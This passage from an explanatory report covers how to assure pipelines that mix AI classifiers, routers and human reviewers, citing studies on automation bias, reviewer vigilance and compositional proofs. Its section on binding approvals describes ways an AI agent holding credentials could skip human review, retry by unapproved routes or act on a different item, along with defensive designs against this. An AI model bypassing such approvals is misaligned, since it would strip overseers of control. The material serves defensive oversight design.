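2. A second model estimates how likely each expert is to be right on each case. It needs only one expert's decision per training case.
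3. A solver finds the assignment with the most expected right answers, within each expert's limit for that batch. A version with weighted training data takes account of the cost of different mistakes.

DeCCaF applies the limits only at the third step, so a manager can change them each day without retraining anything. This makes it one of the more modular designs for routing, although adding a new expert still requires a record of past decisions.

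Alves and colleagues tested the method on simulated bank account applications, about 1% of which were fraudulent, with teams of nine synthetic analysts. Across six scenarios that varied the number of alerts and the cost of mistakes, the method reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. The tests split the cases about equally among the nine analysts and the classifier to check how well the system could model each analyst, whereas a real team would give the classifier far more than a tenth of the cases.

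The period over which a limit applies matters too. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns each expert's abilities during use while keeping to a long-run limit on their workload. An analyst could stay within a long-run average of 250 cases a day and still receive 400 on Monday, so the alert team also needs a daily limit.

### CSIRO's alert-prioritisation study

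The study closest to the alert team's situation comes from CSIRO, the agency behind A2C. In *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built a router that keeps learning during use. Four classifiers together give each alert a priority from normal to critical. If an analyst has already judged an identical alert, the system reuses that judgement. Otherwise, the router either accepts the priority or defers the alert to an analyst and learns from the analyst's answer through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards.

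The simulation covered 12 weeks of work at an average of 400 alerts an hour, using two public datasets of network traffic. It compared the router with the classifiers alone and with a confidence rule that accepted a priority if at least three of the four classifiers agreed.

| Critical alerts | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone, accuracy | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| Confidence rule, accuracy on alerts it processed | 86.4% | 60.0% |
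| Learning router, accuracy on alerts it processed | 97.7% | 100% |
| Share of critical alerts the learning router processed | 99.7% | 63% |

The single analyst was simulated. It took its answers from the datasets' labels, so it was never wrong, and it reviewed alerts for 48 minutes of every hour, day and night. Each review took from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one.

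The 100% figure covers only the alerts that the router had time to process. On CICIDS2017, it processed 348 of the 553 critical alerts and about 10% of all alerts. The rest kept the priorities that the classifiers had assigned. If the classifiers were right on 62.4% of the remaining critical alerts, as Jalalvand and colleagues assume, the whole system was right on about 86% of all critical alerts.

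The true figure may be much lower. At 62.4% accuracy, the classifiers would have mislabelled about 208 of the 553 critical alerts. But when Jalalvand and colleagues compared the methods on matching shares of alerts, the classifiers alone had mislabelled only 21. If these were the same alerts that the router processed, the other 187 or so mistakes never reached it, and the system was right on only about 66% of the critical alerts. If so, a likely reason is that the system sorts alerts by the classifiers' priorities before routing them, so a critical alert mislabelled as normal goes to the back of the queue, where the analyst is least likely to see it.

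The comparison with the confidence rule is also less informative than it looks. An analyst who is never wrong is equally accurate on every case, and in that situation a good measure of confidence is enough to maximise accuracy. The confidence rule relied on a crude measure, a vote among four classifiers, and used more of the analyst's time on normal alerts. The study is therefore better evidence for directing scarce time to severe alerts than for learning what an analyst is good at.

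On UNSW-NB15, the number of deferred alerts fell from 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 an hour in the last 500, while on CICIDS2017 it stayed at 13. A router that improves in this way keeps changing, so test results apply only to the version tested.

### When joint training is worth it

With plenty of data, the measured gains from joint training are mostly between 0.3 and 1.6 points. For the invented team, half a point would mean five more right answers a day. A better separate router could add seven, by catching 95% of unfamiliar alerts instead of 90% and sending the extra ten to the analysts, who would get seven right. Their workload would rise only to 230 cases. Joint training is unlikely to produce this improvement because it learns only from past cases, which don't include new kinds of attack.

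Alves and colleagues also argue that joint training makes a system fragile when staffing changes. A jointly trained classifier may never learn the cases that experts usually handle. If half the analysts are away, the router has to send some of those cases to the classifier, which will perform worst on them. A separately trained classifier has at least been trained to handle every kind of case in its training data.

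Training the model and router jointly makes most sense when one team can retrain both, the same experts will stay available, and either labelled data is scarce or the model has to be small. Joint training might suit a small model on a portable scanner that refers difficult images to the same few specialists. The team would then treat the model and router as one module, with one contract, and retest both after any change.

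A security team with shift work, staff turnover and several suppliers is better off with separate parts. It can use a separate router for unfamiliar alerts, then add a trained router for the familiar alerts that its analysts handle better than the classifier. It should still recalculate the thresholds whenever the classifier's or the analysts' accuracy changes. It should also check the analysts' accuracy after replacing a router, because a new router changes which cases they see.

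## Making human stages work as specified

In the invented example, the analysts' contract guarantees that at least 73% of their findings are right, up to 250 cases a day. But people's accuracy varies more than most software's. It depends on how many cases they have already seen, how much time they have, how common the problem is, and what a machine has already told them. The last factor causes the most trouble for modularity, because it makes the analysts' accuracy depend on the classifier.

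### What wrong advice does to experts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information shows it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for it by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

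| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Nobody rated the mammograms without advice, so part of each gap may exist because right suggestions helped rather than because wrong ones did harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the figures do not apply directly to clinics, because the AI was simulated and wrong unusually often.

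The table still shows why one accuracy figure is not enough for a human stage. If the machine's advice is right in a share q of cases, and the person is right at rate r after right advice and w after wrong advice, then

accuracy = q × r + (1 − q) × w

With 28 of 40 suggestions right, q is 0.7, and the three groups would score about 62%, 64% and 71%. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. If a better system raised q to 0.95 and nothing else changed, the same radiologists would score between 77% and 80%. But r and w would probably change too, as people learned how far to trust the new system. A contract for a stage where people see machine advice should therefore state r and w separately, and name the system version with which they were measured.

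A more recent experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with AI support. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% with AI support. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images less actively, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47.

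The 71% matters as much as the fall because it means that readers working alone found most of the cancers the AI missed, which is what a second stage is for. They lost much of that ability once they could see the AI's output.

The result for false alarms was the opposite. On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI's output and 21% without it. If they had simply followed the AI, this figure should have fallen. Perhaps they became less willing to flag anything in the second round, which would explain part of both results. The experiment cannot show whether this happened, because the AI round always came second and the AI was wrong on nearly half of the cases by design.

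Other studies differ on how well experience protects people from wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. False AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group contributed only 30 such ratings. In a Milan experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

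AI advice can still raise people's average accuracy, even if it makes them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and found that they were better at telling the cancer cases from the others when they used a commercial AI system. Which matters more, average accuracy or catching the AI's mistakes, depends on whether the human stage is there to make decisions or to check them.

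### Time pressure, long sessions and rare cases

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate shown. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but about 7% of the time an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. Time pressure made the errors larger, because hurried experts relied on the AI more, but it did not make these reversals more common. Some reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since people do not always give the same answer two weeks apart.

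Figures from programming suggest that people catch fewer dangerous commands as a session gets longer. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that people have stopped reading. But when Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands, the testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the developer website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session.

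Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own classifier, and a catch rate does not show how many harmless commands the classifier also blocks. Approving a command takes seconds, while investigating an alert takes minutes, so an analyst's attention may not decline at the same pace. But the test is a reason not to count a person as a safeguard merely because they have to click a button. Software may do some checks better, leaving people to make fewer and larger decisions.

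The mix of cases also matters, because people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, made this point about breast screening in remarks reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If 0.4% of screened women have cancer and software removes half of the healthy cases, the rate among the rest roughly doubles to 0.8%. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting cases this way may shift how readily radiologists flag an abnormality, without their noticing. A router can therefore change how a human stage performs even if it passes on no label.

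This creates a problem for the random audit in the alert team's contracts. Only about 3% of the classifier's alerts are unfamiliar, so analysts who know that a case comes from the audit have good reason to expect the classifier's label to be right, and may miss the mistakes that the audit is meant to find. The team should mix the audit cases in with the others, unmarked.

### Whether people and AI do better together

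*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). Combining them improved performance where people alone outperformed the AI, and reduced it where the AI alone outperformed people.

Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) limited a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, to generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the data, which gave them 1,955 results from 420 papers.

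| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 puts the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. A g of −0.35 puts the average combination ahead of only about 36% of scores from the person or the AI alone, whichever does better. So people usually do better with AI's help, but often worse than the AI would do alone. A team that compares its assisted analysts only with unassisted ones will see the improvement but won't find out whether the AI would have done better alone.

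The second comparison uses only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step of the automated review. The averages give a reason to test a particular pipeline, but they are a poor substitute for testing it.

Human-AI combinations did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of the task, which favours dividing work into stages. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

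### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An obvious defence against automation bias is to have people reach their own judgement first. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends this to trainees as the easiest protection against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

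*Bias by Necessity* (2026) provides some experimental support. Participants saw an anchor number either before or after reading background information, then estimated quantities. On average, their estimates covered 51% of the distance from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came second. The paper reports an effect size of 0.52 standard deviations, although its own averages and spreads imply nearly 0.8. The experiment used a general estimation task without AI advice. Because everyone saw the anchor before answering, the result supports showing the evidence first more directly than it supports recording a first judgement.

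A stronger argument for recording a person's first answer is that over-reliance is otherwise hard to measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance if the person was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the person switched. Without the first answer, nobody can tell a switch from an independent mistake. If the first answer matches the AI's, the case provides no information about reliance.

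For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A hypothetical expert who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average weight of about 0.3. In their own experiment, which used a related statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did, and its influence was greater under time pressure.

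A high weight can be reasonable, because moving halfway towards advice is sensible when the advice is independent and about as accurate as the person. The alert team needs to know whether its analysts move further towards good advice than towards bad.

### What to show the expert

The evidence for explanations, a popular remedy, is mixed. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI helped people more when it explained its answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Both findings can be true, because an explanation that makes people more willing to follow the AI helps whenever the AI is right. A team should test explanations on cases where the AI is wrong before counting them as a safeguard.

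Leaving an image unmarked also acts as advice. The product that Taib and colleagues tested marked an area of the image only if its suspicion score was at least 10 out of 100, and readers seem to have taken an unmarked image as a sign that nothing was wrong. Lowering that threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but cases with more marks take longer to read. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives median reading times of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. The threshold should therefore be one of the interface's versioned items.

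In the alert pipeline, analysts would probably get more findings right if they did not see the classifier's label. Of the 220 alerts they receive each day, 180 are unfamiliar, and the label is always wrong on those. Without the label, analysts would get 126 of the 180 right. If seeing it led them to abandon one in ten of those right findings, they would lose about 13 a day. On the 40 familiar alerts the label is nearly always right, but the analysts already get 36 of those right, so it could add four at most. In this invented example, hiding the label is better if wrong labels would overturn more than about 3% of right findings. The team could also reveal the label after the analyst has recorded a finding, which would keep most of the benefit and let the team count the reversals.

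### The effort of disagreeing

Many systems make it easier to accept a suggestion than to reject it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of this difference in effort in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted from company reports by an AI system. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct one.

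The extra work led people to reject fewer figures, both wrong and right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants found no effect. The requirement is therefore a bad choice where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm, as in most security work, but it is not harmful in general.

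Beck and colleagues tested corrections, not written reasons, but the same thing could happen if only people who disagree had to explain themselves. An alert team that wants written reasons should ask the analyst for a reason whichever way they decide.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, nor did starting with three wrong figures instead of three right ones. The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of altered digits but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Participants who were sceptical of AI also caught more errors, although fewer than half of all participants answered the questions about attitudes. Both findings suggest that who checks, and what they know, matters at least as much as how hard they try.

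### Caseload limits and planted cases

The limit of 250 cases a day applies to the whole team of analysts. The test of Claude Code users suggests that the team also needs a limit for each person and each session, since one tired analyst could handle 100 cases without the team exceeding its total. The right limit for alerts is unknown, but the team could find it by comparing accuracy early and late in a shift.

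The team can measure the analysts' accuracy with planted test cases. It adds alerts whose cause it already knows, makes them look like the others, and records how many the analysts get right. The experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions used the same method, but they measured vigilance and did not test whether regular planting improves it.

If the invented team plants five alerts a day alongside 220 deferred alerts and 20 audit cases, the total is 245, just within the limit. That gives about 150 planted cases a month. If analysts get 70% of them right, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the team could detect a fall to 50% but not a fall to 65%.

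| Invented example | Term in the analysts' contract | How the team checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | At most 250 cases a day, including audit and planted cases, with a limit for each analyst and session | Count cases automatically |
| Order | The analyst records a finding before seeing any label | The software withholds the label |
| Mix of cases | Audit and planted cases are unmarked | Ask analysts to guess which cases were planted |
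| Vigilance | At least 70% of planted unfamiliar attacks identified | Compare findings with the known causes each month |
| Reliance | At most 3% of right findings abandoned after a wrong label | Compare first and final findings |

Planting test alerts has side effects. It makes attacks more common among the cases analysts see, which may keep them alert but can also raise their measured accuracy above what it would be without the test. Analysts also lose time on planted alerts that they could spend on real ones. The team must also make sure that nobody shuts down a working server in response to a planted attack.

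### Making an approval binding

A person's careful judgement is of no use if the software can act without it. Before AI agents, the person who approved a change to a program usually also held the credential needed to make it, such as an access token. Now an agent may hold the credential while a person reviews the change in a separate window. In that case, nothing stops the agent from skipping the review or altering the change afterwards.

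*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for actions that are hard to undo, such as merging code or publishing an article. The system stores each decision, along with the evidence the reviewer saw, in a ledger that it can add to but not edit. Only one small program, the commit adapter, can carry out the action, and it does so only if four conditions hold.

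| Condition | What the adapter checks | Invented failure that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The route that the workflow actually took included the required kind of approval | After an error, the agent retries by a route with no approval step |
| Fixed policy and records | The decision used the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start | An approval under last month's rules permits an action today |
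| Same item | The item acted on is exactly the one approved, including any edits by the reviewer | An analyst approves disconnecting server 12 and the agent disconnects server 21 |
| Valid reuse or automation | Any reused decision fits the present case and came from someone still qualified to make it; any automatic rule passed its declared checks | An approval for an earlier, different alert covers a new one |

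The conditions overlap with those Zheng and Yang set for agents' actions in general, but they also cover when an old human decision may be used in place of a new one. Each reuse adds a ledger entry that points to the original decision.

All of this depends on the agent not holding the credential. An agent that held it could call the merge or publishing service directly and bypass the adapter's checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and networks but typically leave the user's credentials within the agent's reach. They suggest three remedies: short-lived credentials that only the adapter receives, network rules that block every other route to the service, and operating-system barriers around the agent. If the agent can't reach the credential, an attacker who took it over could prevent actions but not forge an approval.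 Taking over the adapter or the ledger could still defeat the whole design.

To test the design, Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed its records from 271,035 past decisions and asked how often the system could have skipped the human review. One version reused earlier decisions when the case matched exactly. Another also applied rules that let supposedly low-risk cases through. In the table, disagreement is the share of all decisions in which the system's choice differed from the person's.

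| Past decisions | Number | Reuse only: skipped | Reuse only: disagreement | Reuse and rules: skipped | Reuse and rules: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by AI agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The rule for code, which let through documentation-only changes, saved many reviews with almost no disagreement. The rule for translations, which skipped review for short passages from low-risk subjects that passed checks on terminology and structure, did badly. It removed another 8.21% of reviews but added 5.20 percentage points of disagreement, so it disagreed with human reviewers in about 63% of the reviews it skipped (5.20 / 8.21), or some 12,300 translations.

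Editors often polish sentences that were already acceptable, so disagreement does not always mean error. Even exact reuse disagreed with the recorded decision in about 32% of the translation reviews it skipped, which suggests that people treat the same passage differently on different occasions. The rule disagreed about twice as often. A partial audit found that human editors had often smoothed awkward phrasing or reordered words, and the rule's checks covered neither. Because the ledger records which rule made each decision, the researchers could trace the added disagreement to the rule. This is useful in a modular pipeline because the team can withdraw one rule and leave the rest in place.

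The replay shows that the records can be built, but Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare the design with an approval system in use, so the replay is not evidence that it works better than existing ones. The program that checks whether every route includes an approval made no mistakes on 999 test plans, but the researchers wrote those plans themselves, including the faults in them.

A guarded commit proves that an approval covered the action, but not that the approval was right. The ledger would show no faults even if a reviewer had approved 97% of requests without reading them. A safety case that relies on human approval therefore needs evidence that reviewers were vigilant as well as evidence that their approvals covered the actions taken.

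### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must supply them in a way that enables the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
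- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must also separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check adds less if both people have seen the same wrong match.

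The article mentions automation bias but does not specify how many of a system's mistakes an overseer must catch, or require anyone to plant test cases. The radiologists in these experiments had years of training and still followed wrong advice, so a warning about the bias is unlikely to be enough. A team that wants evidence that its oversight works will have to do more than the article requires, for example by recording people's first judgements and measuring how often they reverse them.

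Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing a stage could therefore bring an older pipeline under the law if it counts as a significant design change.

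## Combining the evidence into a case for the whole

Tests of the router, the classifier and the analysts produce separate results, which someone has to combine into a claim about the whole pipeline. Sometimes this takes only arithmetic. But when two stages examine the same case, the claim also depends on whether they make the same mistakes, which testing each stage alone doesn't show.

### The alert pipeline's total

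Each alert in the invented pipeline takes one of four routes, and only one stage decides the alert. The pipeline's accuracy is therefore the average of the four routes' accuracies, weighted by the number of alerts on each route.

| Invented example | Alerts per day | Accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, decided by the classifier | 760 | 98% | 744.8 |
| Familiar, decided by the analysts | 40 | 90% | 36 |
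| Unfamiliar, decided by the analysts | 180 | 70% | 126 |
| Unfamiliar, decided by the classifier | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Whole pipeline | 1,000 | 90.7% | 906.8 |

The classifier alone would get 784 alerts right, which is 98% of the familiar ones and none of the others. The analysts alone would get 860 right if they could handle 1,000 alerts a day without becoming less accurate. The pipeline does better than either. Compared with the classifier alone, it gains 126 right answers on unfamiliar alerts and loses 3.2 on the familiar ones that the router sends to the analysts. A perfect router would raise the total to 924.

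The total is an average. If the alerts were independent, the daily total would fall between about 891 and 923 on 95% of days. In practice, one attack can set off many alerts, so the total would vary more.

The total also doesn't show that the pipeline is much less accurate on unfamiliar alerts (63%) than on familiar ones (97.6%). If the unfamiliar share rose from 20% to 30%, the total would fall to about 872, even before counting the effect of the extra work on the analysts. A safety case for this pipeline therefore needs a separate claim about unfamiliar alerts, since those include the new attacks.

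### Two checks on the same case

Nobody in this pipeline checks anyone else's decision. Suppose the team adds two checks to catch attacks that an earlier stage has marked as harmless, and each check misses 10% of them. If m is the miss rate of each check and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss the same attack with probability

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If the checks are independent, ρ is 0 and together they miss 1% of attacks. If ρ is 0.3, they miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%. A team that knows nothing about the dependence can say only that they miss at most 10%, the rate if both checks miss exactly the same attacks.

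With a correlation of 0.3, the second check misses 37% of the attacks that got past the first, instead of the 10% it would miss if their misses were uncorrelated. Much higher correlations are possible. Two checks that each missed 10% of attacks would both miss about 9.5% if their misses overlapped as much as those of the same-model AI agents that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested. People's misses can also overlap, for instance when two reviewers have seen the same wrong label.

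### What separate testing can save

Dependence also determines how much testing a team can avoid. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that p is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the team needs enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%. A good approximation, which slightly overstates the number, is

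n ≈ ln(1/0.05) / 0.001 ≈ 3,000

Two independent checks would need far fewer. Each has to miss less than 3.16% of attacks, because 0.0316² is 0.001. To be 95% confident in both results, the team needs 97.5% confidence in each, so the number of attacks for each check is

n ≈ ln(1/0.025) / 0.0316 ≈ 117

That makes 234 trials instead of about 3,000.

The saving is smaller in practice, because a check needs a miss rate well below 3.16% to have a good chance of catching all 117 attacks. If each check missed 1% of attacks, both would pass only about 10% of the time, whereas the pair would pass the 3,000-trial test about 74% of the time. The team could instead allow each check up to five misses in 369 attacks, which gives the same confidence. Both would then pass about 69% of the time, and the total of 738 trials is still only about a quarter of 3,000.

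Without independence, the team could rely only on the better of the two checks. They would have to show that this check alone misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks, which again takes 3,000 trials.

The direct way to examine independence is to test the second check on cases that the first gets wrong. However closely the checks are related,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

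Finding enough of these cases is difficult. If the first check misses 3.16% of attacks, the team needs about 3,700 attacks to collect 117 misses, which is more than the end-to-end test required. Measuring the second check's miss rate this precisely therefore takes more attacks than separate testing saved.

A smaller test can still rule out strong dependence. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, the first should miss about 30 out of 300. The second should miss about three of those 30 if the checks are independent, and about 11 if their correlation is 0.3. The effort required also depends on whether software or people do the checking. If the first check is software, the team can run thousands of stored attacks through it overnight and ask people to look only at the ones it missed.

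### Combining tests with proofs

In many pipelines, every stage has to work. For these, *ScenicProver* uses the lower bound that applies when the dependence between stages is unknown. It does assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, so that a lucky result in one test doesn't make a lucky result in another more likely. Confidence levels then multiply, so two results with 99.9% confidence each give a combined result with about 99.8% confidence.

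*ScenicProver* can also save testing by dividing up the conditions in which a system works. If a system works with probability at least p₁ when condition A holds and at least p₂ when it doesn't, then overall it works with probability at least

p₁ × P(A) + p₂ × (1 − P(A))

One example is an automatic braking system that uses the middle of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the middle reading must be accurate whatever the camera reports. A proof of this covered 35% of the simulated situations, so the whole testing budget could be spent on the other 65%.

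| System | Tested as a whole for 8 hours | Proof for some conditions, 8 hours of tests for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Braking system keeps its distance | at least 91.55% | at least 94.59% |
| Drone flies safely along a wall | at least 99.61% | at least 99.81% |

For the braking system, 15 minutes of testing with the proof gave a better result than eight hours of testing alone. But much of the gain comes from extra information, because the test of the whole system did not use the manufacturers' guarantees. Dividing the system made those guarantees usable, and the result is only as reliable as they are. All the tests were simulations of simplified systems. Writing the proofs may become less of an obstacle. It took people a significant amount of time to write those for the braking system, while Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes. The proof checker Lean verified both sets.

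Proving something about a neural network is harder, because its inner parts have no separate meanings that a proof could use. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) suggested proving a limited claim about the network and using it as an assumption in proofs about the rest of the system. Their example is a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. One proof shows that the car stops in time if the network reports a red light. The other has to show that the network reports a red light when there is one.

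For that second proof, Păsăreanu and colleagues grouped training examples that were close together and had the same label. They then used a solver to try to prove that the network gives that label to every input in the region around each group. For a network that helps drones avoid collisions, they proved this for 125 regions and ruled out particular wrong labels for another 52. The proofs don't cover inputs outside those regions, so they recommend a monitor that detects such inputs and triggers a safe response.

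Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, connect the two halves more tightly. They write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it and W is the physical world. To prove that the system has a safety property Φ, they look for a simpler property of the network, ψ, and prove two things:

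- the network N has the property ψ
- for every function f, if f has the property ψ, then W(S(f)) has the property Φ

In one example, a network steers a car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 units. The car never leaves the road if the network meets one condition: whenever the current reading c and the previous reading p are both within 3.25 units of the centre, its output differs from p − 2c by less than 1.25. A solver can check this condition without a model of the car or the wind.

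This proof guarantees safety with no time limit, whereas fully automatic methods usually guarantee it only for a limited time. Daggitt and colleagues also proved safety with no time limit for a medical device with a neural controller. Earlier work of this kind joined the two halves of the proof on paper, so the property proved in one half might not quite match the property assumed in the other. Daggitt and colleagues' language, Vehicle, generates both versions of the property from a single specification.

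*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces don't preserve the meanings the contracts rely on. For example, the traffic-light proof, even if correct, would be of little use if a software update changed the label "red" to include amber.

These methods would help the alert team only a little. Nobody can write down a property ψ that distinguishes attacks from harmless activity, so the evidence for the classifier's accuracy has to come from tests. A solver might prove something narrower, such as that a slight change in the timing of network traffic never changes the label for inputs in a given region.

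### Safety cases built from modules

A safety case has to explain why all this evidence makes the system acceptable. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, worked out how to divide such a case into modules. The report dealt with aircraft in which many applications share the same computers, where writing a new safety case for every combination of applications would have cancelled much of the benefit of sharing.

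A module of a safety case covers one aspect of the system. Its interface lists the claims it supports, its evidence, its context (the conditions under which its argument holds) and any claims that still need support. It also lists whatever the module takes from other modules. Kelly uses the term "away goal" for a claim that one module uses and another supports. For example, an engineer might argue that a system is safe by showing that each of its functions is safe. This argument works only if the functions are independent, so it refers to a separate module that supports the claim of independence.

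To combine two modules, their authors go through four steps:

1. Match the claims that need support in each module with claims that the other supports.
2. Check that the evidence and context of the two modules are consistent.
3. Check that everything one module takes from the other is really there.
4. Record the agreed match in a contract.

The second step is the hardest. One module might assume an operating temperature of 10–20°C and the other 20–30°C. A less obvious conflict arises if one module's failure analysis treats two components as independent while a diagram in the other shows them connected. Kelly therefore wants the interface to reveal all of a module's context and evidence, including details from deep inside the argument. Parnas wanted interfaces to reveal as little as possible, but nobody can check a hidden assumption. Kelly cites the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket as an example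 of the harm undeclared assumptions can do when engineers reuse a component.

Kelly also warns that combining the arguments for individual parts does not give a complete argument for the whole. The combined effects need separate modules. In a simple example with two applications, the safety case has four modules: one for the whole system, one for each application, and one for their interactions.

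Kelly draws on a European railway standard to find those interactions. The standard separates intended interactions from unintended ones, such as electrical interference. Unintended effects can also travel through intended connections, as when a failed computer sends a stream of meaningless messages down a shared data line.

### What happened when aircraft companies tried it

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, the consortium behind the mission-computer trial, used Kelly's method on a military aircraft and had trouble with the contracts, which Kelly had proposed recording in tables. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that the tables could not easily hold all the necessary information. The tables had no place to explain why one claim was enough to support another, and they did not appear in the diagrams of the argument.

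The group replaced each table with a small argument module, called a contract, that links the two claims and gives the reasoning. The module that needs support refers only to the contract, so it can stay the same when the support comes from somewhere else.

Context remained a problem. In one example, an application needs assurance that programs on a shared computer can communicate only in approved ways. Another module appears to provide this with its claim that the computer keeps its partitions separate, but a note further down limits the claim to partitions p and q. A contract that copied only the main claim would guarantee too much, so whoever writes it must search the whole supporting argument for such limits.

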